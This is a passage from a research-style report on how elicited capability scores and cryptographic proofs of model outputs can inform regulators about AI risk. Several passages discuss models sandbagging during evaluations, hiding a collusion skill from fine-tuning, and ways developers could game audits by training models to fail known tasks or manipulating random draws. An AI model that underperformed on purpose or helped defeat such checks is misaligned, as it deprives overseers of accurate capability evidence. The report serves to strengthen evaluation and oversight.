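Although a score is only a lower bound, it can still help a regulator judge the danger from a particular group of people. The regulator needs to know what those people are likely to achieve, not the best score that any setup could reach. Neither testers nor attackers can try all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. If the testers are more skilled and better funded than the attackers and have tried just as hard, the attackers will probably do no better.

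*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats elicitation as a way to get an upper bound on what a model might do in a particular deployment. The developer replaces the people it fears with a test team that is at least as dangerous. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for. If this team can't get the model to score above 38%, it is reasonable to expect that the terrorists can't either.

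The testers need a clear advantage over the combined pool of attackers. If there are nine groups of attackers, each exactly as good as the testers, and luck decides who finds the best setup, the testers have only a one in ten chance of beating all nine.

A proof of one run with a fixed setup can't show how much effort went into finding that setup. It covers only the final run, so months of work by 100 people and an afternoon's work by one person can produce identical statements. What can be inferred also depends on when the setup was fixed. If the team works on the model for months using practice tasks, then commits to its best setup before seeing the real test, the score can still be evidence of how well an attacker could do. If the developer fixed the setup before the model existed, nobody has adapted it to the model, and an attacker who does so may get a better score.

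Redwood also requires the deployment to stay fixed. Because better scaffolds and training methods keep appearing, Redwood suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short fixed periods and testing again in each. Attackers may benefit from newly published research, but so will the testers, so the testers keep their lead. The committed weights can stay the same each time, but the setup has to change, because rerunning the old setup with the same random numbers would only reproduce the old score.

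Repeated testing helps only if the developer can act on the results, so the weights must stay secure. If a thief has copied them, the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy or add safeguards to it when a later test shows a higher score. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't leak the weights, but it also doesn't show whether the developer keeps them secure. The case for repeated testing is much weaker when the weights are openly released, because the developer would need testers who could match everyone who might improve the model. Redwood doubts that any developer could find testers who could stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

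Even without a human attacker, a model may perform better in use than it did in testing, because it was sandbagging or because something in its real work brings out the skill. Redwood therefore asks for a separate argument that elicitation has removed such underperformance, usually by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. Such training can fail when there are few tasks. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the only task involving collusion with other models is in the test half, the model could hide that skill and the training might never correct it. A fixed setup run on the original weights includes no such training.

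When these conditions hold, the testers' best score can serve as an upper bound on what a named group of attackers could achieve on tasks like those in the test, until techniques improve. Redwood would still add a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. Evidence for most of these conditions would have to come from records of who did the testing, how long they had, and what they tried.

### Ranking two models

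Outside researchers often want to compare models and have no threshold in mind. If two developers each prove a score with the same setup on the same tasks, it is tempting to conclude that the model with the higher score is more capable. The difference in elicited capability between models *A* and *B* is

*C*(*A*, *B̂*) − *C*(*B*, *B̂*) = (*s*(*A*, *e*) − *s*(*B*, *e*)) + (gap of *A* − gap of *B*)

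where *B̂* is the budget that both models get. The proofs supply only the first bracket. If *A* scores 40% and *B* scores 45%, *B* looks stronger. But if *A* has a gap of 30 points and *B* has a gap of 10, *A* can reach 70% and *B* only 55%.

This happened in late 2025 on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, had tested many models with its own standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. It then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The results appear in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

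| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. It solved four more tasks than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, which could be chance, but 16 fewer with Claude Code. The HAL team wasn't sure why. It suggested that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

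The reversal also shows a risk in the common shortcut, described earlier, of ending tests on a new model if it does worse than an older one already judged safe. A developer who had compared these two Opus models only with CORE-Agent could have stopped testing the newer one, although it was far more capable with a scaffold that suited it.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how common this problem is, using nine of HAL's benchmarks and a second collection of agent tests. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that random or irrelevant differences have no effect on the comparison. For ranking models, as opposed to particular pairings of model and scaffold, their formula is

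reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₜ/*t* + *V*ₛ/*k* + *V*ᵣ/(*tk*))

*V*ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V*ₜ is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better than others, *V*ₛ is the equivalent for scaffolds, and *V*ᵣ is the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *k* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except *V*ₛ/*k*. If *V*ₛ is as large as *V*ₘ, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it uses. Using three scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.75.

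On HAL's nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed pairings of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. A proved score applies to one fixed pairing, which these benchmarks already rank reliably, so it doesn't make comparisons between the models themselves more reliable. Hardy and colleagues also found that the scores were substantially less reliable than the rankings, which matters for any rule based on a threshold. Their estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

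They also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models. CORE-Bench Hard had the best agreement of the nine, at 0.852, so a test can preserve most rankings and still get an important pair badly wrong. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also finds that rankings overall stay roughly stable under a new scaffold, even when the scores change. It suggests that most scaffolds may suit all models about equally, so the few designed for one family have little effect on the average. This is more reassuring for a researcher ranking 30 models than for a regulator deciding about one.

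Small differences between the scores developers report for their own models deserve particular caution. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, and that papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances. Using the same scaffold for every model removes that problem, but the scaffold can still suit some models better than others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a test of general assistant tasks, rejected the hypothesis that changing the scaffold affects all models equally. A ranking is safe only when the difference between scores is larger than any plausible difference in how far each score falls below the model's true capability.

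### Trends under a constant setup

If a developer proves a score for each new model with the same setup and tasks, outsiders know that any change came from the model. If three successive models score 20%, 30% and 40%, that is good evidence of progress, but the true rate may be different. If those scores are 5, 15 and 30 points below the models' elicited capabilities, the capabilities are 25%, 45% and 70%, and they are rising more than twice as fast as the scores. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large token budgets makes this a real possibility.

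Keeping the setup constant across models can hide progress completely. Scores for successive Opus models fell from 51% to 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold but rose from 42% to 78% with Claude Code. Scores for successive Sonnet models rose with both, by 11 points with CORE-Agent and 15 with Claude Code.

Redwood Research suggests that a break in a trend may expose sandbagging, because it would be hard for a model to keep its failures in line with a smooth curve. A series of proved scores would help detect such breaks, as long as the developer had promised in advance to publish every score. But a drop is only a reason to investigate, since the fall in the Opus scores might have looked suspicious, yet changing the scaffold reversed it.

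Once the developer has run the first model on the tasks, it can train later models on them, by accident or to influence the score. New tasks of the same kind avoid this but add sampling error. If each model gets a fresh set of 200 tasks, a rise of up to about eight points from 38% could easily be chance. A verifier could use both old tasks for comparison and new ones to check for leaks. It could also ask for two proofs per model, one using the constant setup to compare the models and another using the best setup the developer has found to get a better lower bound for each.

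### Signs of levelling off

Several proved scores for one model can show whether more effort still helps. Suppose a model scores 30%, 38%, 42% and 44% with budgets of one, two, four and eight million tokens. The gains from each doubling are eight, four and two points. If the gains kept halving, all further doublings together would add only two points, and the score would approach 46%. This pattern is much stronger evidence that the model is below 50% than the 44% score alone.

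A trend in scores as spending rises is evidence only about larger budgets with the same scaffold. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists two CORE-Bench Hard runs with different scaffolds, one scoring 33% at a cost of $127 and the other 42% at $169. The run with Claude Code, listed on the page *Claude Code*, scored 78% and cost $87. Someone with only the first two results might have expected another modest gain from spending more.

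The developer can also make scores appear to level off by proving scores for several nearly identical setups. To prevent this, the verifier would need to see the setups, and the developer would have to commit to the whole series of budgets before the first run. Otherwise the developer could leave out the run in which the score jumped.

Two setups with similar scores can solve many more tasks together than either does alone if they solve different tasks. Suppose one solves 76 of the 200 tasks, the other solves 80, and 40 tasks are solved by both. An attacker who tries both setups can solve 76 + 80 − 40 = 116 tasks, which is the 58% that crossed the threshold at the start of this section. Each proved score is well below 50%, but together the proofs show that the threshold is crossed, provided the budget covers both attempts and the attacker can recognise a success. Such cases may be fairly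 common, since Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold often alters which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. A verifier can detect the combined improvement only if the developer publishes the result for each task as well as the average.

### What research papers leave out

All of these inferences depend on knowing the setup, and most academic papers don't describe it fully. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. They could examine the full text of 4,766, and used a language model to extract what each paper disclosed:

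| Detail | Share of relevant full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setup detail that applied | 1.18% |

The last figure represents 36 papers out of 3,052. It rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. None of the 705 papers on education met the standard. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. A reader who learns that "AI" failed at a task, with no mention of tools or reasoning, may mistake a lower bound on capability for an upper limit.

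The full texts are not a random sample, because many papers were behind paywalls, and few of the full texts test dangerous capabilities. Developers' safety reports may well describe their setups more fully. But the omissions are a serious problem for anyone estimating a gap from the published literature, because a score with an unknown setup can't be compared with a later one.

A proved score would supply most of these details if its setup were public, but would leave them out, as the papers do, if its setup were hidden. Ordinary disclosure also takes much less work than a cryptographic proof. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a paper could state the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure, and the reasoning mode in about two sentences.

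## What rules demand of elicitation, and what a proof can show about it

Academics can leave out their setups because nobody requires them to report that information. Developers of the most capable models have stricter duties, which in the European Union cover both how hard they try to elicit a model's capabilities and what they report.

### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can do this for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act in some other way, and signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

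The provision on elicitation says developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk that evaluators bring out too little of a model's ability, or that the model deceives them by sandbagging. The suggested methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to the computing budget, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do. It must also match how the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it the same tools as the products that will contain it.

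Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A developer therefore can't defend a weak setup by saying that its competitors use the same one. But the provision gives no token budget, number of attempts or amount of expert time. The Code is much more specific about the theft of model weights, where developers must plan for outside attackers that include groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For misuse, the Code relies on scenarios that the developer writes itself.

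Other provisions make it harder to comply with a low-effort test. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, they should be able to examine the model's activations and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

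The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access and time. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it may go without them, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is also exempt. One condition is that it scores no higher than the earlier model on a set of light-weight benchmarks. This kind of comparison gave the wrong result for two Opus models when they were run with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The Code reduces the risk of such errors by applying its evaluation standards to those benchmarks too.

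Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all relevant results, an account of how the developer elicited the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also justify its safety margin, which has to allow for under-elicitation.

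According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops. A good first addition would be a description of a typical misuser as concrete as the one of a thief.

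### State laws and company promises

American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. It sets no standard for elicitation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. If those audits only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, they will be only as strict about elicitation as that framework is.

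California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A proof would help a developer show that a reported score was not false, but the developer could still mislead people by presenting that score as the most its model can do.

The companies' own promises have sometimes been more specific than these laws. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to approximate the full capability that an adversary in its threat model could extract, using the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. In an earlier version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to test models without safety training and took account of the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Both companies based their standard on what an attacker could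 do, as the Code does, and left the developer to decide when its testers had done enough.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their 2025 models with the Code's provision. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests of weapons knowledge. These details are useful, but outsiders cannot check them independently.

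### Which duties a proof could meet

A proved score could replace some of that trust. The table shows what it could contribute to each duty in the Code, assuming the elicitation setup is public.

| Duty | What a proof can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report the results | The committed weights got this score on these tasks | Whether the developer left out other results |
| Describe the elicitation | The run used these prompts, tools and limits | What else the developer tried |
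| Supply random samples | The samples come from the proved run | Whether they reveal a real inability |
| Use state-of-the-art elicitation | Which setup the developer used | How it compares with the best known methods |
| Match misusers | How much computing the run used | How much skill and time misusers would have |
| Match expected use | The test used the same scaffold as the developer's product | What other companies will build with the model |
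| Give evaluators enough time and access | Nothing | Records, and the evaluators' own account |

A cryptographic proof is particularly useful for random samples, because without one the AI Office has to trust that the developer drew them at random. For a proof, the developer can commit to every output before the AI Office supplies the random numbers for the draw, which stops the developer from leaving out embarrassing runs. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a broken tool ruined 20 of 200 runs, five random samples would include a ruined one only 41% of the time, while thirty would include one about 97% of the time.

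Someone has to compare a setup with other methods to tell whether it is state of the art. An expert who reads the setup may see at once that the model had no terminal, or had to stop after 2.5 million tokens. The proof shows the expert that the developer used the setup it described.

Effort is harder to judge. Suppose a regulator assumed that misusers had the same resources as the Code's thieves, including a budget of €1 million. Ten attempts at each of 200 cyber tasks would cost about $20,000, at the average of $10 that AISI reported for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. Even if the developer proved all of those runs, they would account for only about 2% of the budget. A serious attacker would probably spend much of the rest on people who study the model and improve the scaffold, and a proof doesn't record their work.

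### Levels of access

Outside evaluators can do some of this work themselves if the developer lets them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
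| AL1 (black-box) | Put questions to it, including a version without safety training, and read its reasoning | Assertions about the test runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on chosen data, change how it samples, see the probabilities of its tokens | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Examine and change its internal activity, control how fine-tuning works | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

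In Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the Code, AL1 is the minimum and AL2 is the current state of the art, though they acknowledge that the Code allows other interpretations. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers, but access has often fallen short even of AL1. They note that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and AISI, had access for less than a week.

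A proved score on its own falls below AL1, because the verifier can't query the model. The nearest equivalent in the AL1 row is the developer's assertions about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A proof would be much stronger evidence than an assurance, but a proof of one run covers only that run, whereas a developer can assert that none of its teams ever got a higher score.

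At AL1, the result still depends on how well the evaluator elicits the model's capabilities. Evaluators can fine-tune the model only once they have AL2 access, and fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that a blue team had missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could eventually help developers grant deeper access without exposing their secrets, but think the tools must first become more efficient.

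### Letting people in

A developer can also answer doubts about its effort by letting outsiders watch the work. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR began to receive this access in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR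 may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR is the only organisation with this much freedom. Infobae describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI announced four pilots in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will work inside the company for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds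 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but argues that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

OpenAI's pilots mostly concern whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work, rather than how well a model could attack a network. Some of the methods would also work for dangerous-capability tests. METR will run its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. A similar review of a dangerous-capability test could establish how many setups the developer tried, who worked on them, and whether they stopped while scores were still rising.

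The drawback is that the public has to trust the evaluators and the terms on which they work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Redactions are also a problem, because OpenAI's terms let it remove some of the evidence for a conclusion that Apollo publishes, although Apollo may explain how this limits its findings.

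A proof could help when evidence is redacted. Embedded evaluators could spend weeks finding the best setup they can, and the developer could then prove the score that setup gives. Readers would still rely on the evaluators' word about how hard they searched, but they could check the score themselves, even if the outputs were too dangerous to publish.

### What the commitment has to fix

Whoever does the testing, a regulator can interpret the score only if the developer commits to the conditions of the test. This is an invented example for a cyber test of 200 tasks:

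| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One without refusals, and the released one | A low score may reflect refusals |
| Scaffold and tools | The agent's exact software, with a terminal and hacking tools | The model may have had no way to act |
| Token budget | 50 million per attempt | Attempts may have ended too early |
| Attempts | Ten per task, and one success is enough | A 5% chance per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent ones |
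| Random numbers | Supplied by the regulator after the commitment | The developer could otherwise pick its worst run |
| Tasks and grading | New tasks, with grading code that the regulator has read | The model may have seen the answers, or the grader may reject good ones |
| Who chose the setup | An outside team, after 20 business days with the model | The developer may gain from a weak setup |
| When they chose it | After practice on similar tasks, before the real ones arrived | A setup chosen before the model existed may not suit it |

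If the developer trained the model further to remove refusals, the original and retrained models need separate commitments, and the regulator needs other evidence that the second came from the first.

The regulator should also ask how many attempts reached the token limit. If the model solved 76 tasks and ran out of tokens on 100 of the other 124, a larger budget might raise the score a lot, but if it ran out on only three, more tokens alone would probably add little. The developer can prove this count from the same run without revealing any outputs.

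A commitment alone doesn't show who made it or when. To record both, the outside team can sign the commitment to the setup and enter it in a public, dated log before receiving the real tasks. The signature shows that the team approved the setup, but the team has to report its hours and failed attempts separately, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe that report.

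## Letting the verifier choose the questions

A regulator that doubts how hard a developer searched for a good setup can do some of the searching itself, if the developer agrees to answer proved queries. In a proved query, the verifier (here, the regulator) chooses a question, and the developer returns an answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

### How a session works

An auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model can break into the small web application from the earlier example could proceed like this:

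1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The two sides agree on how many questions the auditor may ask and how soon the developer must prove its answers.
2. The auditor sends a prompt that describes the application and asks for a first command, along with a random number for the sampling.
3. The developer runs the model and returns its answer, with a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt and random number.
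4. The auditor checks the proof, runs the model's command on its own copy of the application, and puts the result into the next prompt.
5. After each failed attempt, the auditor changes the setup in light of what went wrong. If the model kept guessing about code it couldn't see, for example, the auditor could paste in the source code.

In round *t*, the proof shows that

∃ *W*, *r* : Com(*W*, *r*) = *C* and Model(*W*, *xₜ*, *ρₜ*) = *yₜ*

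where *xₜ* is everything the model reads in that round, *ρₜ* is the auditor's random number and *yₜ* is the answer. The commitment *C* stays the same throughout, but the auditor can choose *xₜ* after reading all the earlier answers. The scaffold, the tools and the grading program run on the auditor's own computers, so the developer has to prove only the model's part of the work.

The developer no longer picks the prompts, and it can't drop runs it would rather not report, because the auditor has every answer. The auditor could still report results selectively, but that doesn't weaken a claim that the model can do something, since one proved success is enough. If the auditor publishes an average, however, readers need to know that it includes every run.

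If the auditor tries setups *e*₁ to *eₜ*, all within the budget *B*, its best score so far is

*mₜ* = max { *s*(*M*, *e*₁), …, *s*(*M*, *eₜ*) } ≤ *C*(*M*, *B*)

The best score never falls as the search goes on. If four setups score 38%, 45%, 41% and 58%, the best score goes from 38% to 45%, stays there, and then reaches 58%, which crosses a 50% threshold. The auditor should still confirm the winning setup on new tasks, in case its score was lucky, but a low score from a fifth setup is no evidence against that result.

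Some details of the proof system affect what the auditor can find. Solberg points out that FlashProve, Anthropic's system, accepts a reply as valid even if the server cut it short. A developer that wanted a low score could stop the model just before it wrote a working command. The auditor can guard against this by sending the text back and asking the model to continue. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer, and the auditor has to vary the wording to make another attempt. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves where the answer ends and can sample using a random number that the auditor supplies, so repeating a prompt can give different answers.

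### Why the commitment comes first

A developer that saw the questions before committing to a model could fit the weights to them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) study schemes in which a developer proves that a hidden model is accurate, fair or private. In the insecure version, the developer receives the auditor's test data before committing to a model and proving its result. Luck and colleagues built a model that could obtain a certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

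Their attack works even if the developer has to prove that it trained the model correctly. The developer runs the training correctly but forges the training data so that the model does well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose the forgery. Similar attacks worked against certificates of fairness and of differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data.

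Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found three vulnerable. Three more gave too little detail to judge, but would be vulnerable if they used public test data, as their designers seemed to intend. The cryptography in these schemes is sound. Each proof correctly certifies a result on the audit data, but it is a mistake to assume that the result will hold on other data.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws test data, which must be independent of the model and its training data. The developer then proves its result on those data. Luck and colleagues show mathematically that a model that passes such an audit has the certified property on the whole distribution, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. The developer can safely see the test data once it has committed, but the auditor needs new data for the next model.

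None of the certificates that Luck and colleagues attacked concerned a dangerous capability. A developer gains from a low score on those, so it would reverse the attack. For example, it could train a model to fail 200 known cyber tasks and prove a score of 10%, even though the model solves 58% of new ones. Luck and colleagues didn't test this, but a model that can learn the right answers to particular questions can presumably learn wrong ones too. Making the developer commit to a model before the verifier chooses the tasks prevents this, because the developer doesn't yet know which tasks the model has to fail. But the developer could still train the model to fail at anything that looks like a hacking test.

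### Random numbers that the developer can't predict

Committing first doesn't help if the developer can predict the audit's random draws, because the developer can then try different commitments until one leads to a favorable draw.

Lim and Yong measured how easy this is in their own protocol, which proves only a random selection of the calculation's chunks. In the simplest version, a public formula derives the selection from the developer's commitments. The developer can falsify a chunk and calculate which chunks it will have to prove. If the false chunk is among them, the developer makes a trivial change and tries again. With GPT-2, each try takes 12.5 milliseconds. Even if each selection had only a one-in-a-million chance of missing the false chunk, the developer would need about three and a half hours, on average, to find one that missed it.

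To prevent this, Lim and Yong want a trusted service to record exactly one set of commitments for each request before anyone knows the random number. The auditor then supplies a fresh number, or both sides use a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. They must agree in advance which beacon number to use, or the developer could pick a convenient one from the past. A retry must not give the developer a new draw. The developer can still refuse to answer after an unfavourable draw, so the auditor must record refusals and decide beforehand how to treat them.

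To convince other people later, the auditor also needs a signed and dated record that the commitment came before the random number.

### Checking an average with a few evaluations

An auditor can confirm an average score without checking every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor with few resources can check a developer's claimed average. In their result, the developer needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations and the auditor only on the order of 1/*g*, where the tolerance *g* is the difference between the largest error the auditor will accept and the smallest error it must catch.

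With *g* = 0.1, or ten percentage points, the developer needs roughly 100 evaluations and the auditor ten, ignoring constant factors. With *g* = 0.01, the developer needs 10,000 and the auditor 100.

In the simplest version of their protocol, the auditor picks about 1/*g*² random questions, and the developer reports a mark of 1 or 0 for each. The auditor confirms that the marks average to the claimed score, then saves work by re-evaluating only a random subset of about 1/*g* questions. If the claimed score is ten points too low, about a tenth of the marks must be false, so each check has about a 10% chance of finding a false one. Ten checks have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching the developer, and thirty have a 96% chance. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

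This helps most when each evaluation is expensive. In a biology test with long written answers, the auditor might pay experts to mark 30 answers instead of several hundred. But the developer's experts and the auditor's may disagree. If they give opposite marks to 3% of the answers, the usable tolerance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.1 − 2 × 0.03, or 0.04. The developer then needs on the order of 1/0.04², or 625, evaluations, and the auditor 0.1/0.04², or about 63. If the experts disagree on 5% or more of the answers, the guarantee no longer holds.

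The protocol assumes that the auditor can get genuine answers from the model for its own checks. When the developer runs a hidden model, the auditor can get these answers through proved queries. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the developer finished training before anyone drew the questions, which is consistent with Luck and colleagues' remedy.

The result concerns an average over a fixed distribution, such as the share of cyber tasks that a model solves with one setup. A developer who claims a false average must lie about many questions, so even a small random sample will probably include a lie. A maximum over setups, however, can depend on a single prompt. If one prompt in a billion raises the score from 38% to 90%, the average over all prompts barely changes, and a random sample of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly miss that prompt. An auditor can therefore confirm the score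 *s*(*M*, *e*) with a small random sample, but not the maximum *C*(*M*, *B*).

### What the proofs cost

In November 2026, Anthropic released the code for FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg converts FlashProve's results into 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter per token. Help Net Security's figure works out to nearly the same, 0.53 picoseconds.

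At 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter, proving one token from a closed model with 100 billion active parameters would take 0.056 seconds. An audit of 100 million tokens would take about 65 days on one chip, or one day on 65 chips. Solberg used a different chip, which he says rents for $2.50 an hour. At that rate, the audit would cost about $3,900.

The other systems in Solberg's comparison would need these times for the same audit, if their cost per active parameter and token stayed the same:

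| System | Text length in the tests, in tokens | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Audit on one chip | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 2,048 | 30.2 | 9.6 years | Yes |
| FlashProve | 1,024 | 0.56 | 65 days | Yes |
| Sable, model that uses all its weights | 4,096 to 16,384 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 56 to 87 days | No |
| Sable, model that uses a tenth of its weights per token | 4,096 to 16,384 | 3.36 to 6.27 | 389 to 726 days | No |

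These comparisons are rough because the systems ran on different chips and prove different things, but they suggest that proving time has fallen by a factor of about 50 in two years. A third system's reported speed is consistent with that. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a company called Attestable that reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, or about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token. That figure comes from the company's blog, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published its code.

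The estimate of 65 days may be too optimistic for two reasons. The first is that FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, far too few for an agent's history. A language model compares each token with those before it, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. With Sable, one text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four texts of 4,096, and the chip ran out of memory in a trial with a text twice as long again.

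The second reason is that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one new token, at the end of the text it covers. A 500-token reply would therefore need 500 proofs. FlashProve takes 223 seconds to make 24 proofs together, so 500 would take about 77 minutes, even for Llama 4 Maverick. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

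FlashProve is also slower when the auditor wants one proof at a time. *Maverick*, a paper on another way of checking answers that shares its name with Meta's model, reports that a single FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds, about six times as long as each proof takes in a batch of 24. But the developer can send its answers first and prove them later, as in the procedure of South and colleagues. The auditor can then ask its next question immediately, and the developer can prove the answers in batches. If the developer can't prove an answer it has already sent, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

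Checking the proofs takes work too. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on one processor thread, or 17 seconds on 24. For Llama 4 Maverick, proving 100 million tokens in stretches of 1,024 would produce about 98,000 proofs, totaling 1.8 terabytes. Checking them all would take 24 days on a single thread, or about a day with 24 threads each checking a different proof, so an auditor with one good computer could keep up.

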